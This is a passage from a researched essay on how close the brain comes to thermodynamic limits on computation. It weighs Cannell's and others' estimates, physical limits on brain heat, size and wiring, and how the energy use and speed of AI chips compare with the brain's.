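But moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Slowing it down at the other end can recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell agrees that light and superconductors can carry signals without this loss, but he rules out light inside a chip because its wavelength is about a thousand times too long, and superconductors because they need cooling. DaemonicSigil replies that superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that Cannell's objections are about practicality rather than thermodynamics.

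The match with real chips is also weaker evidence than it looks, because textbook electronics gives the same number without any tiles. A millimetre of chip wire charged to 1 volt stores about 100 femtojoules, which an ordinary chip turns into heat when the wire switches. The stored energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it would be about 1 femtojoule, whereas Cannell's model gives 10. An engineer can also recover part of the stored energy by changing the voltage gradually, as Vaire does in its test chip.

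Cannell's third premise, about the synapse itself, accounts for the largest part of the disagreement. He regards a synaptic operation as roughly one multiplication with 8-bit precision, which means telling 256 levels apart. A synapse is an analogue device that represents a number by how many ions flow. If N ions flow on average, the count varies randomly by about the square root of N. To keep this variation below one part in 256, N has to be about 256 squared, or 65,000, which Cannell rounds to 100,000 charge carriers. At the brain's low voltage, that many carriers use about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules. For 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

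Cannell points out that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic transmission, as his calculation predicts. He supports his figure of 8 bits with research on artificial networks, which seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn. Direct measurements in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, suggest about 5 bits. A synapse with 5 bits of precision would need only about 1,000 carriers, 64 times fewer. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but expects the more precise ones to account for most of the total.

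DaemonicSigil asks why the multiplication has to be analogue. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and then discarding them erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy is less than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure of 6,000. A synapse needs tens of thousands of ions to represent a number, much as tally marks need one stroke per unit, while eight on-off switches could hold the same number.

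Cannell called the 0.32 figure nonsense, because a real digital multiplier contains thousands of transistors and the wires between them. He estimated that a digital circuit doing everything a synapse does would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least 1 electronvolt, plus about ten times that for its connections. On those assumptions, the digital version would use more energy than the synapse. But these are the same assumptions as in the first two premises. A simple 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, and if each of these 120 parts loses about one bit of information, the Landauer limit for the whole circuit is only around 2 electronvolts. Nearly all of the remaining thousands of electronvolts come from assuming that every switch and wire loses its stored energy as heat.

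A cortical synapse uses a measured 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second, or 85,000 to 150,000 electronvolts. If it handles one spike in that time, it uses 14 to 25 times Cannell's minimum, so the brain would be above the limit even by his own standard. If the minimum is instead 0.32 electronvolts, the synapse uses 300,000 to 500,000 times as much.

When a commenter pressed him, Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation", and that reversible or quantum computers could eventually be more efficient. He considered them too remote to matter, and said in 2023 that the field of reversible computing was more or less Frank and some graduate students. Vaire has since built a chip with a saving of 30 per cent, but that doesn't settle whether the approach will ever be practical.

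*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, drew other objections. One commenter couldn't see how a synapse might be anywhere near a thermodynamic limit when each spike releases some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell then has to pump back, losing energy in the process. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on a single bit, because it also stores a weight, multiplies by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the weight as it learns. The commenter replied that this still didn't explain why the job needs 10,000 molecules. Cannell's noise calculation does explain it, but only for a device that represents numbers by counting.

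Another commenter objected to calling synaptic events operations at all. A computer might need 10^15 operations per second to simulate the particles in a container of gas, but the gas isn't performing those operations. Similarly, multiplication may be a good model of what a synapse does, but unlike a chip, a synapse can't multiply any two numbers a programmer gives it. Cannell replied that how well a system uses its hardware is a separate matter from how efficient the hardware is, and that graduate students also waste most of a chip's capacity. That distinction is fair, but it means that his argument, even if every premise holds, covers only the brain's components, and a brain made of near-perfect synapses could still do long division in a very roundabout way.

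I think DaemonicSigil is right about the thermodynamics, but Cannell may still be right that evolution had little room to improve a computer made of salt water, membranes and leaky fibres.

 

### The 79 per cent estimate

In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, published in June 2026, Ma and Guo estimate that the brain has an energy efficiency of up to 79 per cent, which puts it even closer to the limit than Cannell does. They measure this against the Landauer limit itself, without Cannell's allowance for reliability. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged on a sphere and found that they settle into long repeating patterns of spikes, which depend on the exact times of the first few spikes. They propose that the brain stores information in these patterns. Their estimate follows from this in four steps, most of which appear in their preprint, *High-performance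 neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025).

1. Counting the possible patterns gives the brain a storage capacity of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes.
2. If the brain runs through all of this every 50 milliseconds, and each operation involves three 64-bit numbers, it performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second.
3. If each operation erases two 64-bit numbers, or 128 bits, the Landauer limit at body temperature comes to 2.37 watts.
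4. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, and 2.37 is 79 per cent of 3.

The arithmetic is correct, and 3 watts is close to Levy and Calvert's total for the cortex, but the first step assumes far too fine a time resolution. The number of patterns depends on how finely a neuron can distinguish the times of spikes. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, but Ma and Guo assume a resolution of 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the Planck time, which physicists often treat as the shortest meaningful interval. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, a system that changes to a distinguishable state within one Planck time must contain at least 3 × 10^9 joules. Converting an average neuron's entire mass into energy would yield only about 1/2,000 of that.

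Ma and Guo also made a lower estimate, which doesn't use the storage figure and starts from 8.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At 128 bits per operation, the minimum power is 0.03 watts, which lowers the brain's efficiency from 79 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even this estimate assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 times a second. At that rate, with each spike using two billion ATP molecules, the cortex alone would need nearly 3,000 watts.

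The figure of 128 bits is also generous, because it assumes that a synapse handles numbers with 64 bits of precision, while measurements suggest about 5. If the brain instead performs 10^15 operations per second, in line with Carlsmith, and each operation erases two 8-bit numbers, or 16 bits, the limit is 10^15 × 16 × 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per second, or about 5 × 10^-5 watts. The 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication are about 60,000 times this minimum, and its full 20 watts are about 400,000 times the minimum.

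Ma and Guo reasonably describe their limit as "merely a rough reference", but they also treat the closeness of 2.37 to 3 as support for their model of the brain. That closeness can't support the model, because the assumptions are so loosely constrained that the same method could have produced almost any percentage, including some above 100.

### What the gap means for forecasts

The dispute began with a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI able to improve itself could become vastly more capable than people in a short time. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky said in late 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, and used this as evidence that evolution left a great deal of room for improvement.

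Whether six is a good number depends on which minimum we use.

| What is compared with its minimum | Energy used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| Computing and communication, in Ma and Guo's model | 1.26 |
| One synaptic operation, with Cannell's minimum of 6,000 electronvolts | 14 to 25 |
| 10^15 operations per second, erasing 16 bits each, on 3 watts | 60,000 |
| One bit sent across a blowfly synapse | 290,000 |
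| One synaptic operation, with DaemonicSigil's minimum of 0.32 electronvolts | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| One bit learned by a synapse, from Karbowski | 7 million |
| One bit computed by a cortical neuron, from Levy and Calvert | 100 million |

A factor of a million is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the brain and the Landauer limit, and is if anything in the middle of the range. A machine a million times more efficient than a brain may still be impossible to build, because it would need devices that recover nearly all of their stored energy, and such devices barely exist.

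Cannell's forecast depends on how far engineers can improve on the brain in practice. In *Brain Efficiency* he reasons that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could keep improving by about that much after AI matched the brain. That might take two decades at the usual rate, though an AI designing its own hardware could do it much faster. If the brain is already near those limits, matching it uses up most of the possible improvement, and later progress has to be slower. Cannell also thinks the process that made the brain's hardware efficient probably did the same for its learning methods, which would leave less to gain from better software, though he admits this part of the case is softer. In 2023 he expected mostly smooth growth, with the most dramatic change around 2048.

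Commenters on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputed Cannell's inference from efficiency to speed of progress. They argued that better software can do the same work with fewer operations, and that the energy used per operation doesn't limit this reduction. They added that an AI could acquire more chips. Cannell replied that chips take time to make, and that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was not yet making a million of its best chips a year. This was a real obstacle in 2023, but it came from the number of factories rather than from physics.

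A machine can also use more energy than a brain. One commenter in the *$250 prize* thread imagined an AI that was as capable as a person but needed 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 2 dollars an hour, well below the minimum wage in most rich countries. Cannell replied that the world produced less than 5 terawatts, enough for only 250 million such machines. That limit offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because the 10-gigawatt site that SoftBank plans in Ohio could run half a million of them day and night.

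*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues, by contrast, that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. It cites Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which used 21 megawatts to perform 1.685 × 10^18 operations per second. But at that efficiency, 10^15 operations per second take only about 12 kilowatts, and 10^17, the top of the range that Carlsmith found plausible, would take 1.2 megawatts. Only 10^21, which Carlsmith thought very unlikely to be necessary, would take 12 gigawatts. A machine also needs enough memory and the right software, but energy alone doesn't rule out a machine that matches a brain, or many such machines working together.

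Efficiency matters much more for a machine that has to carry its own power supply, and Cannell gives this as one reason robots lag behind other AI. A 60-kilowatt-hour electric car battery would run a 20-kilowatt computer for three hours and a brain for four months.

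## Heat, size and speed in a living brain

All the energy a brain uses ends up as heat inside a closed skull, and blood removes most of it. Blood enters through the arteries at body temperature, warms in the capillaries (the narrowest vessels) almost to the temperature of the tissue, and leaves through the veins. *Thermal Regulation of the Brain* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports that the jugular vein, which drains the brain, therefore holds warmer blood than the carotid artery, which supplies it.

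Some heat also leaves through the skull and scalp. When surgeons expose the cortex, its temperature can fall 5 or 10 °C below the body's core temperature. But the temperature of the outside air hardly affects tissue more than 2 or 3 centimetres below the surface unless blood temperature changes too. Nearly all the heat in the deep brain has to leave in the blood, so the temperature there is easy to estimate.

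### How hot a faster brain would get

Tissue warms until the blood removes heat as fast as the cells produce it. At that point:

temperature rise = power ÷ (blood flow × heat capacity of blood)

The rise is how much warmer the brain is than the blood entering it. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) use this balance in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* to calculate how much heat electronic probes could safely add to a mouse's brain. They give blood a density of 1.05 grams per millilitre and a specific heat of 3.9 joules per gram per degree, so warming a millilitre by 1 °C takes about 4.1 joules. A human brain receives about 750 millilitres of blood a minute, or 12.5 a second, so the blood removes about 51 watts for each degree of warming. At 20 watts, the rise is about 0.4 °C.

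If the same brain ran faster, with the same energy per spike and the same blood flow, its power use, and therefore its temperature rise, would grow in proportion to its speed.

| Speed | Heat produced | Rise at 750 ml of blood a minute | Blood needed to keep the rise to 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 20 watts | 0.4 °C | 0.06 litres a minute |
| 10 times faster | 200 watts | 4 °C | 0.6 litres a minute |
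| 100 times faster | 2 kilowatts | 39 °C | 6 litres a minute |
| 1,000 times faster | 20 kilowatts | 390 °C | 59 litres a minute |

A brain running a thousand times faster would produce 20 kilowatts of heat. At normal blood flow, it would have to be about 400 °C hotter than its blood to get rid of that heat. Damage would begin in less than two seconds, because the heat would warm the brain's 1.4 kilograms of tissue by nearly 4 °C a second. Keeping the rise to 5 °C would take nearly a litre of blood a second through an organ with a volume of about 1.3 litres, while a resting heart pumps about 5 litres a minute to the whole body.

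The calculation slightly overstates the heating, because the brain's upkeep wouldn't have to speed up along with its signals. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, cites an estimate that signalling uses about four times as much energy as everything else. If only the signalling ran a thousand times faster, the temperature rise would still be more than 300 °C.

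### Why heat is not the first limit

The brain is far from overheating at its present speed. In *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, Karbowski (2009) calculated how much heat neurons produce when they pump out the sodium that enters with each spike. In his model, the deep brain is 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than the blood. This is less than 0.4 °C mainly because he counts only the pumps in the grey matter, where most of the cell bodies and synapses are, and these produce about 5.5 watts of heat.

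In this model, halving the diameter of the fibres doubles the temperature rise. Thin fibres have more membrane for their volume than thick ones, so if they filled the same space, more sodium would enter through the membrane and the pumps would produce more heat. Karbowski took a rise of 5 °C, to about 42 °C, as the most a brain can stand. To reach it, the average fibre would have to shrink from 0.45 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) to about 0.05. His 2014 review puts the temperature that causes irreversible damage at 43 to 44 °C. It again finds that the cortex stays well below that temperature and that its wiring would have to be about ten times thinner to reach it.

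Real neurons would also stop working properly long before they reached hundreds of degrees. When a neuron fires rapidly, sodium enters faster than the pumps can remove it. The pumps approach their top speed, and each ion takes less work to move because the concentrations inside and outside are closer. In the model, the temperature of a human brain therefore peaks at 0.5 to 0.6 °C above that of the blood, however fast the neurons fire. At around 50 spikes a second, the sodium concentration inside a typical fibre can briefly reach the level outside, which would be devastating for the neuron if it lasted.

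The oxygen supply also limits how much the brain can heat itself. A millilitre of arterial blood carries about 0.2 millilitres of oxygen, enough to release about 4 joules by burning glucose. Warming that millilitre by one degree also takes about 4 joules. So tissue that gets both its oxygen and its cooling from the same blood can heat itself to only about 1 °C above the blood, even if it uses all the oxygen. The brain is 0.4 °C warmer than the blood and already uses roughly 40 per cent of the oxygen. Extra blood would increase oxygen and cooling in the same proportion, so the limit would stay at about 1 °C.

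Heat therefore hardly constrains a healthy brain at its present size and speed. At the present blood flow, the brain could produce about 13 times as much heat before it was 5 °C warmer than the blood, but it would run out of oxygen at about 2.5 times its present heat output. Both limits rule out the thousandfold speed-up. Even if the brain had an outside power supply, blood could not cool it at that speed.

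### Two arguments that cooling shaped the brain

Jacob Cannell gives cooling a larger role in *Brain Efficiency*. He estimates temperatures with the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiating it from its surface, and finds that a brain running at gigahertz speeds (a billion steps a second) would produce around 10 megawatts and be far hotter than the surface of the sun. By the same formula, a sphere with the actual brain's volume of 1.3 litres and power of 20 watts would settle at about 7 °C in empty space. At a thousand times the power, it would reach about 1,300 °C.

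In a LessWrong thread that offered a prize for checking Cannell's post, one commenter objected that this is the wrong formula, because brains and chips lose heat by contact with something cooler. The commenter also disputed Cannell's claim that a smaller brain would be harder to cool, arguing that if every dimension of the brain were halved, its wires would be half as long and use half the power. Its surface area would fall to a quarter, so each square centimetre would have to pass twice as much heat. But the heat would have half as far to travel, which doubles the flow for a given temperature difference, so the brain would be no hotter than before. The commenter was not confident about the last step.

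Cannell replied that he had used the radiation formula only to show how hot a device would get without active cooling, and that cooling the present brain was not a serious challenge. He added that synapses need the same energy however short the wires are, so a smaller brain would still produce most of the heat but have less surface. He is right about the synapses, but blood carries heat away from the whole volume of the brain, so its outer surface is not the main constraint. A brain half as wide with the same blood flow would be no warmer than ours. The difficulty would be fitting enough blood vessels into an eighth of the space.

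Cannell concluded that the brain is perhaps 10 to 100 times larger than a computer of equal power would have to be, partly because of cooling. Another commenter said instead that the brain uses 10 to 100 times less energy than something its size could, because energy was scarce. The oxygen calculation supports the second description. Cannell said that the temperature scaling was not one of his core claims.

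In 1990 the anthropologist Dean Falk proposed that our ancestors evolved a network of veins that gave the brain extra cooling, and that this allowed it to grow. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) summarises this "cranial radiator" hypothesis. Some of the anatomy fits. The veins that pass through the skull have no valves, so blood cooled at the scalp can flow inwards, and the forehead has one of the highest densities of sweat glands on the body.

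But the deep brain depends on arterial blood for cooling, and humans have no good way to cool that blood just before it arrives. Cats, dogs and sheep have a carotid rete, a knot of fine arteries surrounded by cooler venous blood. Wang and colleagues explain that the main arteries in humans run alongside veins only for short distances, and that they are too wide and their blood too fast for much heat to pass between them. They think the fluid around the brain may provide some of this cooling instead. Karbowski rejects Falk's suggestion that heat was a major constraint on brain size. In his model, a mouse and an elephant have similar brain temperatures because blood reaches every part of the brain.

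This doesn't fully refute Falk, since Karbowski's safety margin assumes that blood reaches the brain at a normal temperature. Somebody running in hot weather may have blood at 40 °C, which leaves a margin of about 2 °C rather than 5. Better cooling may well have helped early humans stay active in the sun. But it would have protected them from the heat of their muscles and the weather, and the brain's own heat would still be a weak reason for brains to have stayed small.

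### Food and firing rates

Food has probably limited brains more than heat has. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that an ape has limited time to eat each day and must divide the calories between its body and its brain. Great apes other than humans have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9 per cent of their energy, and they spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, which use about 20 per cent of our energy. She believes our ancestors could feed this many neurons only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the calories in food available.

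For anyone with enough to eat, that limit has largely gone. Another 20 watts for the brain would take only about 410 extra kilocalories a day. Delivering the energy to the neurons is harder. The cortex's energy supply depends on its capillaries and on glia, cells that support the neurons, and more of either would leave less room for synapses. The capillaries could increase somewhat without displacing many synapses, because they fill only 1 or 2 per cent of the cortex, while the neurons' fibres fill about two thirds.

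The energy supply also limits how often neurons can fire, though estimates differ widely. Marblestone and colleagues cite 0.16 spikes a second as the average that a primate's cortex can sustain. Karbowski used the brain's glucose consumption to estimate an average of 1.7 a second in humans and 6.2 in mice. Hofman cites a maximum of 7 ± 2 spikes a second, averaged over all axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes to other cells). That maximum is only about four times Karbowski's human average.

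The lowest estimates are probably too low, because they relied on measurements from squid. During a spike, sodium flows into the neuron and potassium then flows out. If the two flows overlap, they partly cancel, and the neuron has to let in extra sodium and pump it out again. In a squid's axon at 18 °C, about four times as much sodium enters as the spike needs. In mammals the figure is only about 1.3 times. *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* (Yu, Hill and McCormick, 2012) attributes most of the difference to warmth. In the paper's model, a warm neuron closes its sodium channels sooner, so the flows overlap less. It also fires more often, which uses more energy, and total energy use is lowest between 37 and 42 °C. So although cooling lowers the Landauer limit, a cooler brain would probably use more energy for its signals.

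### Larger brains

A larger brain can hold more neurons, but it is harder to wire. If each of U units sends a fibre to every other unit, they need U(U − 1) fibres, which is 90 for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred. Brains avoid most of this growth by connecting mainly nearby neurons. The chance that one cortical neuron connects directly to another is about 7 in 10,000 in a mouse and about 1 in a million in a human, according to Karbowski.

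Even so, wiring takes up a growing share of the space as brains get larger. White matter, which consists of long-distance axons, makes up 9 per cent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35 per cent in humans. Hofman extends the trend to primate brains larger than any that have existed. At 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size, white matter would fill about half of the brain. Beyond about 3,500 cubic centimetres, the space left outside the cortex and its wiring would start to shrink. This space holds the brainstem and the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and it would disappear at a brain size of about 8,750 cubic centimetres.

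Hofman argues that a brain's processing power would also peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres. This is a reasonable guess, but the model calculates volumes rather than processing power, and it extrapolates well beyond the largest primate brain. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 10 kilograms and has a volume of more than 9,000 cubic centimetres, so the ceiling of 8,750 cubic centimetres can apply only to brains built like those of primates.

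Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. They travel at about 10 metres a second in small axons insulated by a fatty layer called myelin, and at about 1 metre a second in axons without it. In axons without myelin, speed grows only with the square root of the diameter. If a brain doubles in width, such an axon must be four times as thick to carry a signal across it in the same time. It must also be twice as long, so it takes up 32 times the volume, while the brain has only eight times the volume. An axon with myelin needs only about eight times the volume, because its speed is nearly proportional to its diameter, but a larger brain also has more neurons to connect.

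In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick combined these drawbacks in a rough calculation. They measured intelligence by how much stored information a brain can compare with its input in a given time. On this measure, a brain with four times the volume of ours would be only 15 per cent better, and one with eight times the volume would be 12 per cent worse.

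Much of the loss comes from blood vessels, because a wider brain needs longer and thicker ones to reach its interior. The share of the brain that vessels fill doubles each time the brain's width doubles. If that share is about a fourteenth now, it would be more than half in a brain eight times as wide. Overheating alone would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times as wide as it is now.

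The percentages depend heavily on the measure used. Cochrane and colleagues assume that every thought requires signals to cross the whole brain, but much of the brain's work happens within small regions. A larger brain might react more slowly and still solve harder problems if given enough time.

### Thinner fibres

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances that signals travel. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the brain does, but in primates most of them stay small. Scientific American reports that a rodent with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human has, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human.

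The next step would be thinner axons, but noise makes them unreliable. Ion channels, the proteins that let ions through a neuron's membrane, are so small that random thermal motion sometimes opens one at the wrong moment. In a thick axon this has little effect, because the other channels outnumber it. In a very thin one, a single channel can let in enough charge to start a spike when there is no signal to send.

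In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated how thin an axon could be before such noise made it useless. They put the limit at a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, which is also the diameter of the thinnest known axons. The average axon in the cortex is about 0.3 micrometres thick. Laughlin gave a higher limit, 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, in Douglas Fox's 2011 Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*. The noise increases steeply as axons get thinner. According to Laughlin, the thinnest ones probably fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

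Noise therefore sets a higher minimum thickness for axons than heat does. In Karbowski's model, axons could be as thin as 0.026 micrometres before the brain overheated, about a quarter of the limit set by noise. Stiffer channels in neurons would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to open. Raising the barrier in a memory bit involves the same trade-off between reliability and energy.

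Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead. Diminishing returns fit the evidence better than a single maximum size does. Each way of improving the brain makes something else worse, and every evolutionary step has to produce an animal that can survive.

### What carries over to machines

Unlike a brain, a machine doesn't need to keep its parts within 5 °C of its coolant or get its energy from that coolant. The 20 kilowatts that would destroy a brain in seconds are about the output of ten electric kettles. About 14 litres of water a minute, roughly the flow from a bath tap, could remove this heat while warming by 20 °C. The water would still have to reach the hot parts quickly enough, which can be a serious problem in chips, but a designer can spread those parts over a larger area.

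Wiring and noise affect machines too. Connecting each of U neurons or processors to all the others takes U(U − 1) wires, and longer wires take up more space and add delay. But electrical signals travel around ten million times faster than spikes in small myelinated axons, so a machine can be far larger than a brain before distance slows it down as much. Transistors, the switches in chips, also become unreliable when they are very small. According to Scientific American, the presence or absence of one boron atom could change how a transistor about 10 nanometres across behaves. Engineers can respond by changing the material or the design, whereas evolution has been limited to ion channels for some 600 million years.

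## How efficient and how fast AI hardware can become

The newest AI chips perform about as many multiplications per joule as the brain performs synaptic operations. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and its neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, which makes 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 20 watts of power.

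Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and NVIDIA's newest is called Rubin. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre. Together they could perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 14 trillion per joule. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so this equals 7 trillion multiply-and-adds per joule, near the bottom of the brain's range.

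| Hardware | Energy counted | Trillions of multiply-and-adds per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Brain (synaptic operations) | Whole brain | 3.5 to 35 |
| Rubin, 4-bit numbers | Whole data centre | 7 |
| Rubin, 8-bit numbers | Whole data centre | 3.5 |
| Rubin, 16-bit numbers | Whole data centre | 0.8 |
| H100, 16-bit numbers | Chip only | 0.7 |

The figure for the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and leaves out the rest of the data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for only about 40 per cent of the power in an AI data centre, so the H100's figure would drop to about 0.3 with everything included. On that basis, Rubin is nearly three times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits. Switching Rubin from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises its efficiency almost ninefold. Much of the recent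 progress has come from using less precise numbers, and there isn't much room left below 4 bits.

The chip figures are also peak rates, whereas the brain's is an estimate of its sustained rate. NVIDIA's design allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for the whole data centre, while AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for the chip alone. That leaves only 0.2 to 0.7 kilowatts per GPU for everything else, so the 40,000 GPUs may not all be able to run at full speed at once.

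### Whether a synaptic operation equals a multiplication

A synaptic operation may be equivalent to more than one multiplication. A synapse has its own chemistry and timing, and it can learn while it works, whereas a weight in a chip stays fixed until a separate training process changes it. Carlsmith allowed for up to 100 arithmetic operations per synaptic operation. At 100 operations, Rubin would perform the equivalent of 0.14 trillion synaptic operations per joule, and the brain would be 25 to 250 times as efficient.

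In some ways, a synaptic operation is also less useful than a digital multiplication. A synapse releases its neurotransmitter partly by chance, so the same spike can have a different effect each time, whereas a digital multiplication always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An engineer can also copy a digital weight exactly to a million other chips.

Some of the brain's extra computing might happen in dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's signals and combine them before passing them on. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps a network learn. They replaced the simple units in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with units that had 4, 16 or 64 branches. To keep the number of weights the same, they cut the number of units to a half, a quarter or an eighth. With a quarter of the units,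 the network performed about as well as the original.

So the branches let the network do the same work while sending a quarter as many signals between units, but they did not make each weight more useful. The simulated branches were much simpler than real dendrites, so the effect in the brain could be larger. Still, the experiment is some evidence against the top of Carlsmith's range.

### Moving the weights

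Sending fewer signals saves energy because computers use far more energy to move numbers than to calculate with them. Wu and colleagues cite about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much.

Most of this difference comes from charging the wires, since a longer wire takes more charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. A number coming from a memory chip one centimetre away travels about 40,000 times as far.

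AI chips reduce the distance data travels by using high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that a current stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second on 40 watts. That is 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte, or 12 per 4-bit weight. Rubin's 4-bit multiply-and-add takes about 0.14 picojoules, so fetching a weight still takes about 85 times as much energy as using it once.

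The chip can avoid most of this overhead if it uses each weight many times after fetching it. A language model can process all the tokens in a question at once, so the chip uses each fetched weight for many tokens. But when the model generates an answer, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token.

Batching, or processing many requests together, solves much of this problem. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of every request in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as m + k/b, where m is the energy of the arithmetic for one token, k is the energy to fetch the weights, and b is the number of requests. Suppose a model has 100 billion 8-bit weights, or 100 gigabytes. Fetching them takes about 2.4 joules, and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.03 joules on Rubin.

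| Requests in the batch | Fetching, joules per token | Arithmetic, joules per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Processing a hundred requests together reduces the energy per token by a factor of almost 50. Beyond that, arithmetic uses most of the energy, and larger batches mostly make users wait longer.

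Requests cannot share the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results a model stores for every token as it works through a text. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* that Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, needs 15.75 gigabytes of cache for a user with 64,000 tokens of text. Thirty-two such users need 504 gigabytes, which is more than the weights take up. The chip has to read each user's cache separately, so batching helps less with long texts.

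The brain needs no batching because its weights don't move. Each synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it, in the same place, whenever a spike arrives. This makes the brain efficient with a batch of one, though it can't follow a hundred separate conversations at once.

It also stores far more than a chip does. Measurements of how much synapses vary in size suggest that each holds about 4.7 bits. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, Olin-Ammentorp calculates a total of 59 to 590 terabytes. A single Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, between 200 and 2,000 times less. But a rack of 72 has 20.7 terabytes, so 3 to 29 racks could hold as much as a brain. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, they would use between half a megawatt and 5 megawatts. (This is the capacity of the synapses, and nobody knows how much of it a person fills with anything useful.)

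### Clock speed and thinking speed

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a processor running at 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles a second. The ratio is ten million. It would be two million with a maximum firing rate of 1,000 times a second, and nearly three billion with the average rate of 0.7 times a second.

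None of these ratios measures how much faster a machine can think, because a chip's clock tick and a neuron's spike do very different amounts of work. The brain's hundreds of trillions of synapses can act at the same time. A chip has far fewer multipliers than a large model has weights, so it must process the weights a portion at a time, and it usually spends most of that time waiting for data from memory.

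Memory bandwidth gives a much better estimate of speed. The H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the chip reads each of them once per token, the most it can produce is 3,300 ÷ 100 = 33 tokens per second. At 2 gigahertz, that is about 60 million ticks for each token. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and at two tokens per word this is about 7 tokens per second. So the model is about five times as fast as a speaker, and not 10 million times. (A real H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need two chips, which could read half the weights each and double the speed.)

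Rubin reads 19.2 terabytes per second, enough for 192 tokens per second from the same model. Dividing the weights among more chips increases the speed further, but the chips have to exchange results several times in each layer of the network. Davies and colleagues calculate the time per token as:

time per token = the longer of (arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time

Davies and colleagues assume that chips exchange data three times per layer, and that each exchange takes 1.5 millionths of a second when more than 16 chips take part. In a model with 100 layers, the exchanges add up to 450 millionths of a second for each token, so even with infinitely fast memory the model could not exceed about 2,200 tokens per second. For Llama 405B on chips similar to NVIDIA's previous generation, they predict 86 tokens per second with 8 chips and 776 with 128. They conclude that hardware can reach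 2,000 tokens per second, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms.

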